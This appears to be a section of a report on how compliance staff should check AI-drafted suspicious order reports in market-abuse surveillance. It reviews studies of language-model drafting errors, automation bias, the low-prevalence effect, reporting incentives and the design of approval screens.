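In minutes 11 to 17 of the review, the analyst checks whether the client might have cancelled because it had already bought the shares elsewhere. The broker's routing records show no purchases by this client on any trading venue that morning, but they do not cover orders placed through other brokers.

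In minutes 17 to 22, the analyst checks whether the price moved. The highest bid was the same at cancellation as at entry in four of the six sequences, so a price change cannot explain most of the cancellations. The log also shows that the client's system sent the instructions to cancel, and that neither the broker's risk controls nor a lost connection triggered them.

In minutes 22 to 28, the analyst compares this morning's orders with the client's previous 60 days. In that period the client entered 150 buy orders of at least 40,000 shares. About 30% of them traded at least in part, and those the client cancelled had typically been open for about four minutes. None of this morning's 12 buy orders traded, and the client cancelled each of them about a second after a small sale. In one sequence the sale took 50 seconds, and the client left the buy orders in place until it went through. A single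 sequence could have been a change of mind, but the suspicion is reasonable because the cancellations followed the sale in six sequences, however long the sale took.

Between minutes 28 and 40, the analyst finds no related derivatives and no messages about the orders. Three traders share the client's login, so the report can identify the client firm but not the person who placed the orders. The analyst writes this down instead of guessing which trader it was.

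When the analyst signs the report, nobody at the broker knows why the client cancelled, or whether it was really buying through someone else. The broker also cannot tell whether the large orders led other traders to raise their prices. The trading venue is better placed to find this out, because the rules require it to have software that can replay the whole order book, which contains every member's orders.

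The firm's records let an analyst verify much more here than in the takeover case, because the timing of the cancellations is evidence of what the client was doing.

### Checking a draft written by a language model

Leading banks already use language models every day to write narratives and summarise alerts, according to 1LoD. An analyst given such a draft starts from a finished explanation and looks for the records behind it, while an investigator starts from the records and may reach a different explanation. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), which describes a system for finding accounts that move criminals' money, reports that analysts formed a first hypothesis faster from a written narrative than from a chart of risk factors. This saves time if the narrative is right, but a wrong narrative starts the analyst on the wrong hypothesis.

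Suppose software drafts the report on the takeover case and gives the time of the order as 11:42 instead of 10:42, because it added an hour for summer time when the time was already in London time. The order then appears to come after the newspaper story, so an approver might reject an otherwise sound report. Checking the time against the order record would reveal the mistake.

Suppose the draft also states that the client's spouse advised the bidder. The account form shows that the spouse works at a law firm, and the announcement shows that this law firm advised on the bid, but neither shows that the spouse worked on it. To catch this invented link, the approver has to read both sources and check that they support the whole sentence, not just that they exist.

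An omission is harder to catch because no sentence in the draft leads the approver to what is missing. If the draft leaves out the March email, an approver could check every sentence, find them all true, and sign a report that makes the client look more suspicious than the records do. To find the email, someone has to go back to the client's messages and look for reasons the suspicion might be wrong.

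### What studies of AI drafts and investigations found

The published tests closest to a STOR narrative concern money laundering. In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) first gave case data directly to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now old. The models wrote coherent drafts in simple cases, but in complex ones they invented interactions and transactions, even when told not to add anything. Correcting the drafts used up the time they had saved.

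The researchers then built a system in which separate AI agents detect the type of crime, write the draft and check it. Six investigators at a financial technology company rated the results, giving completeness 3.52 out of 5 and efficiency 3.06. The paper presents these scores as drafts that are 70% complete and save about 61% of the time, but the scores are opinions on a five-point scale, where even the lowest mark would convert to 20%. The paper doesn't report how many drafts the investigators rated or how many errors they found, so it provides little basis for deciding how closely to check a draft.

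*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* measured errors in the written reasons, using synthetic alerts. Its full system retrieves evidence and changes or removes facts to see whether the answer changes accordingly.

| Measure | Model alone | With retrieved evidence | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts, dates or sequence inconsistent with the evidence | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Reference to a bank policy that does not exist | 14% | 5% | 2% |
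| Cited evidence exists | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Cited evidence contains the names and figures in the sentence | 54% | 83% | 88% |

Retrieval made the biggest difference to the citations. In the full system, about one sentence in eight still cited evidence that didn't contain the facts stated. When the researchers removed an important piece of evidence, the full system adjusted its reasoning properly only 76% of the time, which suggests that some citations had little to do with how the model reached its answer. Real case files are messier than synthetic ones, so a firm should probably expect worse results from a similar system.

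*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four models on six kinds of document work in finance and scored 5,093 outputs. The models made no mistakes when copying fixed fields from synthetic fund documents, which is encouraging for the prices and volumes in Section 2. They were right only 80% of the time when checking whether a closing balance matched a list of transactions, with the best model at 99% and the worst at 32%. On real company filings, 7% to 8% of the passages they cited did not exist.

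The models' stated confidence was almost useless for spotting errors in summaries. It scored 0.52 at separating right statements from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. An approver should therefore check a sentence even when the software reports high confidence in it. Repeating a task may be more informative. When Ahuja had the models compare several documents three times, all the answers agreed in only 53% of cases. Differences between two drafts of the same report would at least show an approver where to look first.

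Recent models can still leave out much of what they should report. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released this year, on tracing stolen funds in 24 real cryptocurrency cases. In the median case, 95% of the transfers it listed belonged to the case, but it found only 66% of those it should have listed. In the three largest cases, more than 85% of its listed transfers were correct, but it found fewer than 2% of the relevant ones. An approver who checked a sample of the listed transfers would have found few errors and could not have told how many transfers were missing.

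Searching more widely would not always have helped. In one case, the model's searches returned all 189 relevant transfers, but its answer included only one. Some omissions were defensible, though. In another case, the model left out 193 transfers it had seen, but 192 of them had an amount of zero. A report on a single share purchase involves far fewer records, so these rates should not carry over to it directly. They are more relevant to suspected manipulation over several months, with thousands of orders.

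A form can also look complete and still be missing facts. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compared AI-written disaster reports with professional ones. For Cyclone Idai, the AI drafts covered the expected topics about as fully as the professional reports. But across three storms, the AI drafts included only 5% to 11% of the official figures published the same day. The models had worked from social media posts that mostly lacked those figures, so better models could not have supplied them. Surveillance software that receives orders but no emails will likewise lack any facts found only in the emails, though it may still fill in every section of the template.

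Models may also treat an empty search as evidence of innocence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, on 1,247 cybersecurity alerts using five investigation methods. Real attacks accounted for 225 of the alerts, and every method missed at least 40% of them. When the searches found no records, four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. In a market abuse case, a draft might report that the client sent no relevant messages because the software had searched the wrong mailbox. An approver needs to know which accounts and dates the search covered.

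Asking the model to review its own work made its decisions less accurate. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132. Ahuja also found that a second pass didn't improve accuracy. The cybersecurity researchers got much better results when a second AI agent challenged the proposed decision without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third judged between them. This cut missed attacks to 3.1% while sending 18.4% of alerts to analysts, slightly more than the 18% that were real attacks. A separate challenger may therefore be worth trying on draft STORs, although it can only use the records it can access.

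Results from market surveillance itself cover less of the analyst's job. Kellaway and Withanawasam, in *How London Stock Exchange Group is detecting market abuse*, describe a system built on Anthropic's Claude models that judges whether news was likely to move a price. This helps an analyst decide whether a trade before the news is suspicious. ZenML's *AI-Powered Market Surveillance System for Financial Compliance* (2025) reports 100% precision on non-sensitive news and 100% recall on price-sensitive news. If the system has only these two labels, both figures mean that it never labelled a price-sensitive article as non-sensitive, which it could have achieved by labelling almost everything sensitive. Even a perfect system of this kind would not show whether the client knew the news in advance.

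In Nasdaq's test of AI in its surveillance product, analysts estimated that the AI cut investigation time by 33%, according to Markets Media's *Nasdaq Enhances Global Market Surveillance with GenAI* (2024). *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) argues that tests of such tools should also measure whether the narratives they write are complete and faithful to the evidence. A firm can check this by having an analyst investigate a few old cases from scratch and comparing the findings with the software's drafts.

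### Checks for 5 minutes and for 40

With five minutes, an approver can make these checks on a draft about suspected insider dealing:

- Compare the time, time zone, price and quantity with the order record (one minute).
- Match the suspect's name, date of birth and account number to the client file (one minute).
- Open the source of the fact on which the suspicion most depends, such as the spouse's employer (two minutes).
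- Search for news published before the order (one minute).

For suspected manipulation, the approver should spend the last three minutes replaying one or two of the sequences in the order log. Either way, this review would catch the wrong time and probably the invented link, but not the missing email. It leaves the messages, calls, trading history and other accounts unchecked, so it is adequate only if someone else has already investigated them properly.

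With 40 minutes, the approver can repeat much of the investigation:

- Open the order records and the 12-month history, and recalculate the draft's comparisons (ten minutes).
- Trace every name, time, amount and link in the draft to its source (ten minutes).
- Search news, research and the client's messages for innocent explanations, noting which mailboxes and dates the search covered (twelve minutes).
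- Look for trades in related instruments and in connected accounts (five minutes).
- Add to the report any facts that weaken the suspicion, and whatever the firm could not establish (three minutes).

This would probably find the March email if the firm had kept it and the search covered March. It would still miss long recordings that nobody has time to play and conversations on channels the firm does not capture. The client's intent, any inside knowledge and any trades through other brokers would also remain unchecked, and the firm could rarely settle these even with more time.

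## Automation bias in approving reports

An approver who has 40 minutes to check a draft report may spend only five, because the draft looks finished and the previous 20 drafts were fine. This kind of automation bias leads approvers to sign too readily, as do penalties for failing to report. The same team may make the opposite mistake with alerts and dismiss too many.

### Wrong recommendations and missing ones

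Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error. A person makes a commission error by following a wrong recommendation, and an omission error by missing something because the machine did not raise it. Both can happen with drafts and with alerts:

| | The software gets something wrong | The software raises nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Draft report | The approver signs a report on a client whose trade had an ordinary explanation | The approver signs without seeing an email that weakens the suspicion |
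| Alert | The analyst closes a reportable alert that the software ranked as low risk | The analyst never looks at a second account that bought the same share |

In the earlier takeover case, the reviewer could make a commission error by accepting the draft's invented claim that the client's spouse advised the bidder, and an omission error by overlooking the March email that the draft left out.

A commission error can lead to a missed report as well as an unfounded one. If software wrongly recommends closing an alert and the analyst agrees, the firm doesn't file a report that it should have filed. To find out whether its staff rely too much on software, a firm therefore has to check both the alerts they close and the drafts they sign.

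### Experiments in simulated cockpits

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on automation bias in 1999. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report for the US space agency NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map.

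Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
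| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses than the students without it on the 88 ordinary events, and about six fewer on the 12 events where the aid failed. That is a net benefit if every event matters equally, but an approver is there mainly for cases like those 12, where the software fails.

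They did not think the aid was especially reliable, either. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a study in which pilots showed a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. On a simulated flight, virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. Afterwards they said that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. A firm therefore learns little by asking approvers whether they trust the software.

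The students had about ten seconds to react to a gauge, while an approver has minutes or hours, and the extra time should reduce errors. But the students could see that the aid was wrong by glancing at another part of the screen, whereas an approver has to open a different system, where the records may be old or incomplete. The experiment gives good reason to expect the same two kinds of error at sign-off, but the 65% and 41% figures can't be used to estimate how often they occur there.

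### Why people accept a ready answer

Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance", the usual explanation for automation bias, can hide several different causes. They add that the favoured responses, training and new procedures, do not address all of them. At least four causes are plausible at sign-off.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not prevent it. A compliance officer who approves reports between checking new clients and answering traders' questions is in a similar position.

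Skitka's results give little support to the idea that the attention an officer saves on checking improves their other work. The students with the aid tracked the moving target no better than those without it, and they found the whole task just as difficult.

Approvers also come to trust software because of its record. If 5% of drafts are unfounded and an approver sees eight drafts a year (about the average for the firms in ESMA's count), the approver has a 66% chance of seeing no unfounded drafts in a given year. If the approver signs an unfounded draft, the client will not know to complain, so the software's record looks better to the approver than it is.

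In Skitka's study, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people check more when they have seen a system fail.

A finished draft also affects how the approver looks for evidence. An approver who has just read that the client's spouse advised the bidder will look for the law firm's name in the bid announcement, find it, and perhaps stop there. Skitka distinguishes two ways a ready answer could mislead people: they may not look at the other evidence, or they may see it and give it too little weight. Putting the account form on the same screen as the draft would help an approver who never opens the form, but it might do little for one who discounts what the form shows.

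Finally, people make less effort when they share responsibility. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. Skitka also cites an earlier study in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen. Working in groups of three, they made more than twice as many errors as they did alone.

A second person may add less than a firm expects. Skitka's team tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Both members of a pair had to monitor the instruments, and one also had to solve arithmetic problems. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and having a partner made no significant difference to either number.

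At a broker, an analyst investigates and drafts the report before an officer reviews and signs it, so each can assume that the other has checked carefully. An officer whose name is on a report has more to lose than a student in a laboratory experiment, which ought to make the officer more careful. But the officer's signature adds very little if the officer relies on the analyst's work and the analyst was less careful because an officer would review it.

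### Errors too rare to notice

Better software makes unfounded drafts rarer, but people tend to miss rare things. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images miss far more targets when few of the images contain one. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a 2026 paper, notes that it also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners, and that most attempts to reduce it have had little success.

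*Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

At the invented firm from the earlier sections, one alert in 5,000 (0.02%) deserves a report. If its analysts found only 27% of these, they would catch about 16 of the 60 reportable cases each year. This is not a forecast, because a player scans a picture for a visible object, while an analyst reads and reasons about a trade. Part of the laboratory effect also comes from hasty answers that people can correct if given the chance, and a slower review should allow for that.

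Still, experts miss a lot even when lives depend on their work. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal breast screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers.

Unfounded drafts are far more common than reportable alerts. At 5% of drafts, they would count as frequent by the standards of the game, so rarity alone probably does not explain why an approver misses them. Rarity would matter more if the software improved until only one draft in 1,000 was unfounded. An approver who receives eight drafts a year would then see an unfounded one every 125 years on average.

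When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them but also raise fewer false alarms, according to Cox (2026) in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. This suggests that people need stronger evidence before reporting a target and stop searching sooner. An approver affected in this way would seldom reject a sound draft, which might look like good judgement, but would also approve more unfounded ones.

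A competing effect is that people widen their idea of what counts as a problem as clear examples become scarce. An approver might start rejecting drafts over small faults. Cox has studied the role of feedback in these effects. Approvers get very little feedback, so it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger at sign-off.

### Professionals who resisted the AI's advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and the result looks like the opposite of automation bias (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The experiment took place in the summer of 2023, so it predates current AI models.

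The researchers first had 528 members of the public do sums for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay a loan. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had done more sums or repaid more. One group of 460 decided alone. Another 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals in the last two groups which AI they had.

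The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, but not very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points better, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The professionals earned no more than the people who had decided alone, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. The researchers concluded that this was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

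But the advice still influenced the professionals, who tended to favour women without AI and men with the generic AI. The Commission's own summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

The important finding for sign-off is that people can reject a lot of advice without being any good at spotting bad advice. An approver who rejected 45% of drafts at random would look very independent, but would stop sound reports at the same rate as unfounded ones.

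Approvers will probably follow software more than the professionals in this experiment did. They had all the facts about both applicants on one screen, and most people have opinions about whom to hire, so the AI saved them little work. An approver usually knows nothing about the client beyond the draft report, which can save an hour of work. The experiment also presented the AI's reasons as plus and minus signs, and a well-written narrative may be more persuasive.

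In interviews with 13 of the participants, people said they got no feedback on whether their decisions had been right and wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. They also saw themselves as representing their employer, and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. A compliance officer with the same attitude might approve a doubtful report because the firm fears a fine.

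The closest evidence from financial crime is a very small study of money laundering. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, three full-time analysts used a new detection system for a month. It gave them 302 alerts, compared with 211 a month before. The share worth pursuing rose from 61% to more than 89%, so the number not worth pursuing fell from about 82 to about 33. The analysts said that the written narratives reduced the mental effort of triage. The narratives also included warning signs that the analysts did not normally monitor, so a good narrative may prevent some omission errors.

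These good results also create the conditions for automation bias. The analysts now find that about nine alerts in ten are right and come with a helpful explanation. Their comments show that the work became easier, but not that they would reject a persuasive narrative about an innocent customer. A firm that introduces such a system for market abuse should expect its own analysts' feedback to be ambiguous in the same way.

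### Dismissing alerts and approving drafts

Analysts who see mostly false positives may stop taking alerts seriously, which is known as alarm fatigue. At the invented firm, an analyst who reads 100 alerts a day sees a reportable one about every 50 working days. Because all the others come to nothing, the analyst learns to expect the same of the next one. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* describes the same problem in anti-money-laundering work, where analysts spend much of their effort on routine alerts and can miss the truly risky patterns among them.

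Alarm fatigue and the low-prevalence effect both lead to missed cases. With the low-prevalence effect, an analyst may search an alert properly but miss signs of abuse because such cases are so rare, whereas an analyst with alarm fatigue may hardly search at all, having already assumed that the alert is a false positive. Either way, the firm's records show a closed alert with a short reason. Alarm fatigue may explain why some of the daily lists at Canaccord Genuity led to no escalations for years, but the reviewers there were also inexperienced and overworked.

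The same team could dismiss alerts too readily and also approve drafts too readily, because both responses are usually right. At the invented firm, dismissing an alert is correct 4,999 times in 5,000. If 5% of drafts are unfounded, approving a draft is correct 95 times in 100. Somebody who learned only from experience would pick up both habits.

The easier choice also differs between reviewing alerts and approving reports. An analyst can close an alert with a click and a standard reason, while escalating it takes more work. Signing a finished draft is quicker than rejecting it, because an approver who rejects it has to find a fault, explain it, and perhaps tell a colleague that several hours' work was wasted. In a small firm, the same person may well do both jobs on the same day.

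Approving unfounded reports does not make up for missing reportable cases. Suppose tired analysts miss 12 of the firm's 60 reportable cases, and the approver signs 12 unfounded drafts along with the 48 sound ones. The firm files 60 reports, the correct number, but a fifth of them are about people it had no grounds to suspect, and 12 likely abusers go unreported. Telling the approver to be less strict would only add unfounded reports.

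### A thousand drafts

Suppose an approver reviews 1,000 drafts, 50 of them unfounded, and rejects 40% of the unfounded drafts and 2% of the sound ones.

| | Unfounded | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| Filed | 30 | 931 | 961 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The approver stops 20 bad reports, lets 30 bad ones through and wrongly rejects 19 good ones. That makes 951 of the 1,000 decisions correct. Signing every report unread would have made 950 correct, so on a simple count the review adds one correct decision.

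The approver is much better than chance at finding unfounded drafts. A random selection of 39 drafts would have included only about two unfounded ones, and the approver found ten times as many. But there are so many sound drafts that, even with a 2% error rate, the approver wrongly stops almost as many sound drafts as unfounded ones.

The review is worthwhile for a firm that thinks reporting an innocent client is much worse than losing a justified report, but a firm that thinks the opposite would do better without it unless it can improve the review. The firm might still submit some of the 19 good reports if the approver returned doubtful drafts for more work instead of rejecting them.

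The same approver's value changes a great deal with the quality of the drafts:

| Unfounded drafts per 1,000 | Bad reports stopped | Bad reports filed | Good reports lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 120 | 180 | 14 |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 20 |

The approver helps a lot when the software is poor, although 180 bad reports still go out. With very good software, the approver rejects five good reports for every bad one stopped. The approver stops as many bad reports as they reject good ones when about 48 of every 1,000 drafts are unfounded. These calculations assume that the approver's skill stays constant. As the software improved, the approver would probably catch less than 40% of unfounded drafts, because they would trust the software more and see unfounded drafts less often. They might also reject less than 2% of good drafts, since an approver who trusts the drafts rejects fewer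 of every kind.

An outsider cannot tell from the approval rate alone whether the review works, because the approver signs 96.1% of drafts and a perfect approver would sign 95%.

### Penalties for not reporting

An approver may also sign a weak draft because that is safer for the firm, which risks a fine for a missed report but hardly ever for an unfounded one. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006; journal version 2011), the economist Előd Takáts modelled this incentive for banks that report suspected money laundering and argued that more reports can mean less information.

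The model makes five main assumptions:

- A short report cannot convey everything the bank knows, so the government mostly learns whether the bank reported or not.
- The government fines the bank only for unreported transactions that later prove to be money laundering, and never for unnecessary reports.
- The bank is never certain, so any transaction might be money laundering.
- The bank has to monitor all transactions as well as report the suspicious ones, and both cost money.
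- Nobody can check afterwards how suspicious a transaction looked to the bank at the time.

The bank reports a transaction if the fine it expects for not reporting is greater than the cost of filing, or β × I × F > c. Here β is the probability that the transaction is money laundering, given what the bank has seen, I is the probability that the government uncovers the truth without a report, F is the fine, and c is the cost of filing.

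In a hypothetical set of 1,000 transactions, 100 are money laundering, and the bank's monitoring classifies 90% of each kind correctly. Then 180 transactions look suspicious, and half of them are money laundering. The other 820 look innocent, but ten of them (about 1.2%) are money laundering too. The example also assumes that the government uncovers 1% of the cases the bank does not report, and that filing a report costs £100.

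With a fine of £500,000, the bank expects to lose £2,500 by not reporting a suspicious transaction but only £61 by not reporting an innocent-looking one, so it reports only the suspicious one. The government wants this outcome because half of the reports it receives are about real money laundering.

If the fine rises above £820,000, the bank expects to lose more than £100 even on an innocent-looking transaction, so it reports all 1,000. Only one report in ten is then about money laundering, the same proportion as among all transactions, so the reports no longer help the government decide where to look. The fine can also be too low. If monitoring costs £10 per transaction, a bank that faces a fine below about £31,000 saves money by not monitoring at all.

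Takáts suggested lower fines, or a fee for each report that the government could pay back to the industry as a whole. He also pointed out that technology could cause over-reporting by making reports cheaper to file. If software that drafts reports cuts the cost of filing from £100 to £10, the fine at which the bank in the example starts to report everything falls from £820,000 to £82,000. The £500,000 fine that used to work well is then far too high. Careful human review adds back some of the cost, which is a reason for it regardless of how many errors the approver catches.

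American figures fitted the model. Fines and restitution payments for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of suspicious activity reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But much else changed after the September 2001 attacks, including what the government wanted banks to look for, so these trends are weak evidence that higher fines made the reports less useful.

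Later research from Europe is mixed. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that reports increased in most countries while their quality fell, as Takáts would predict, but not in the Netherlands. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections led Italian banks to file more reports, especially if the authorities took further action, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. So pressure from a regulator can produce useful reports as well as defensive ones.

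dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, also used Italian data, from 2009 to 2012, and concluded that bankers probably did report too much. They thought that unnecessary reports had increased while missed cases had become fewer, which may have deterred some criminals. They inferred the fall in missed cases from their own model, however, because nobody can count money laundering that went unreported. If they are right, over-reporting has a benefit that has to be weighed against the harm to the people reported.

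Takáts's assumptions fit STORs less well than the American reports he studied. A STOR has room for detailed reasons, so the FCA can tell a strong suspicion from a weak one. UK and EU firms must also keep a record of their reasons for not reporting, which lets a regulator check later whether a decision to close a case was sensible. The FCA receives few enough STORs that its staff can triage every one.

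The person who signs may still have a strong incentive to approve. If the firm is fined for a missed report, the file may show who decided against it, whereas an approver almost never faces consequences for an unfounded report. This can look just like automation bias, because in both cases the approver signs nearly everything. An approver who doesn't notice that a draft is weak needs to check more carefully, but one who notices and signs anyway will keep doing so until the firm makes it safe to reject weak drafts.

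## Arranging the approval step so that the analyst decides

The way a firm arranges the approval step affects how readily an analyst accepts a weak draft report. For example, it matters whether the analyst sees the draft or the records first, and how much work it takes to reject the draft. Researchers have tested several arrangements, but with decisions about meals, X-rays, court files and card payments rather than suspected market abuse. Some arrangements made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but few made them more accurate overall.

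Trials with online workers probably overstate automation bias among compliance officers, and perhaps also how much a remedy would help them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on their own kind of work, while five of the nine used online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend.

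### Recording the approver's own view first

The approver reads the order record, the account file and the news, then records "report", "do not report" or "cannot tell" with one sentence of reasons. The screen shows the draft only after the approver has recorded this decision. This adds about two minutes of writing, since the approver should read those records anyway.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea on 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of them wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. These were the results for meals where the AI was wrong:

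| | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | Not applicable |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 64% |
| Suggestion delayed in one of the three ways | 27% | 48% |

The delays helped on these meals, but people without AI still did much better. Across all the meals, the delays made no measurable difference to accuracy.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested nineteen veterinary radiologists, who each read 40 X-rays. The eleven who saw the AI's findings at once agreed with 71% of the problems it flagged, and the eight who recorded their own findings first agreed with 65%. Both groups took a little over three minutes per image on average. After seeing the AI's findings, the second group revised only 70 of their 10,560 findings, although the AI was more accurate than they were. On findings where experts seldom disagree, the second group was correct more often than the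 first when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less often when it was right (94% against 96%).

Other results are also mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three measures of this kind failed to reduce bias in judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own view. A firm that mainly wants accurate decisions on average has little reason to prefer one order. But the approver's job is to catch the software's mistakes, and for those the evidence leans towards deciding before seeing the software's conclusion.

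The measure fails if the approver already knows what the software concluded. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the list of waiting cases showed the AI's prediction, and some radiologists used it to choose the software for reading each case. A queue sorted by risk score would give a compliance officer the same kind of clue. Even if the queue isn't sorted by risk, the officer can infer something from it, because a draft report exists only if someone thought the case reportable. A firm can weaken that clue by mixing in cases that an analyst investigated and recommended closing. Fifty of these a year, at 40 minutes each, would take about 33 hours.

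The approver should also keep their first view out of the software until its draft is final. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that a doctor's stated diagnosis could make a model's answer better or worse. If the software adapts its draft to the approver's view, agreement between the two isn't evidence that either is right.

### Showing evidence before the score

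Two studies tested how a risk score affects fraud analysts' decisions. The same three professionals took part in both, deciding whether online card payments were fraudulent. They first saw only the payment data, then the data with a model's score, and finally also an explanation listing the six facts that had most affected the score. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), half the payments were fraudulent. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) used the true share, 15%, and let analysts escalate doubtful payments to a senior colleague.

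| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Frauds caught, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | Escalated, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 60 | 77% | 49% | 79 | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 49% | 51 | 2.2% |
| Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 | 81–83% | 38–41% | 58–67 | 2.6–3.2% |

With the score, the analysts were about as accurate as a coin toss in 2021. In 2022 the score seemed to improve their accuracy, but that measure is misleading because approving every payment would have been right 85% of the time. The score saved the analysts 28 seconds per payment but didn't help them catch more fraud, and it more than halved the number of cases they thought worth a second look.

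In the 2022 study, explanations slowed the analysts down compared with the score alone and did not improve their decisions. The analysts caught fewer frauds with explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant and may be due to chance. They were nonetheless certain of 27% to 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% with the score alone. Explanations made of randomly chosen facts worked about as well as real ones. The study had only three analysts, who saw the stages in a fixed order, so the exact figures deserve little weight and practice may explain some of the gain in speed.

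A firm should leave the score and its explanation off the approval screen, because a STOR has to rest on facts about the trade, and the approver can read those directly. The score may still be useful for ranking alerts.

It would be a mistake to hide the recommendation for good. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of medical emergencies, an AI summary of the information did not significantly improve diagnoses on its own, but a summary with a recommendation improved decisions. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) gave about 400 online workers advice from a language model on law-school reasoning questions and a counting task. On the reasoning questions, people whose first answer differed from the advice behaved as follows:

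| Form of the advice | Kept their own answer when the advice was wrong | Followed the advice when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer and explanation | 44% | 66% |
| With a one-line reminder to verify | 56% | 71% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 52% |
| Argument only, answer left out | 63% | 58% |

The last two versions mostly made people more sceptical of all advice. People also took much longer when the answer was left out. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between accepting good advice and accepting bad advice, and only on the reasoning questions. But each person saw it just four times, and an approver who sees the same warning on every draft will probably stop reading it.

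### Writing down the best innocent explanation

Before opening the draft, the approver writes down the strongest innocent explanation for the trade, names records that would support it, and searches them. The writing takes two or three minutes and the search perhaps ten. In the earlier takeover case, the client's sale of four other holdings would suggest a move into fewer, larger investments. Searching the messages for evidence of that move would turn up the March email that the draft left out.

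The evidence for this measure is indirect. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that made people question an AI's plan for a writing task. Asking them to examine the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental effort, but users found a "what if" prompt more helpful. In the meals experiment, people who liked the system more also did worse when it was wrong. A firm therefore shouldn't choose its approval screen by asking approvers which one they prefer.

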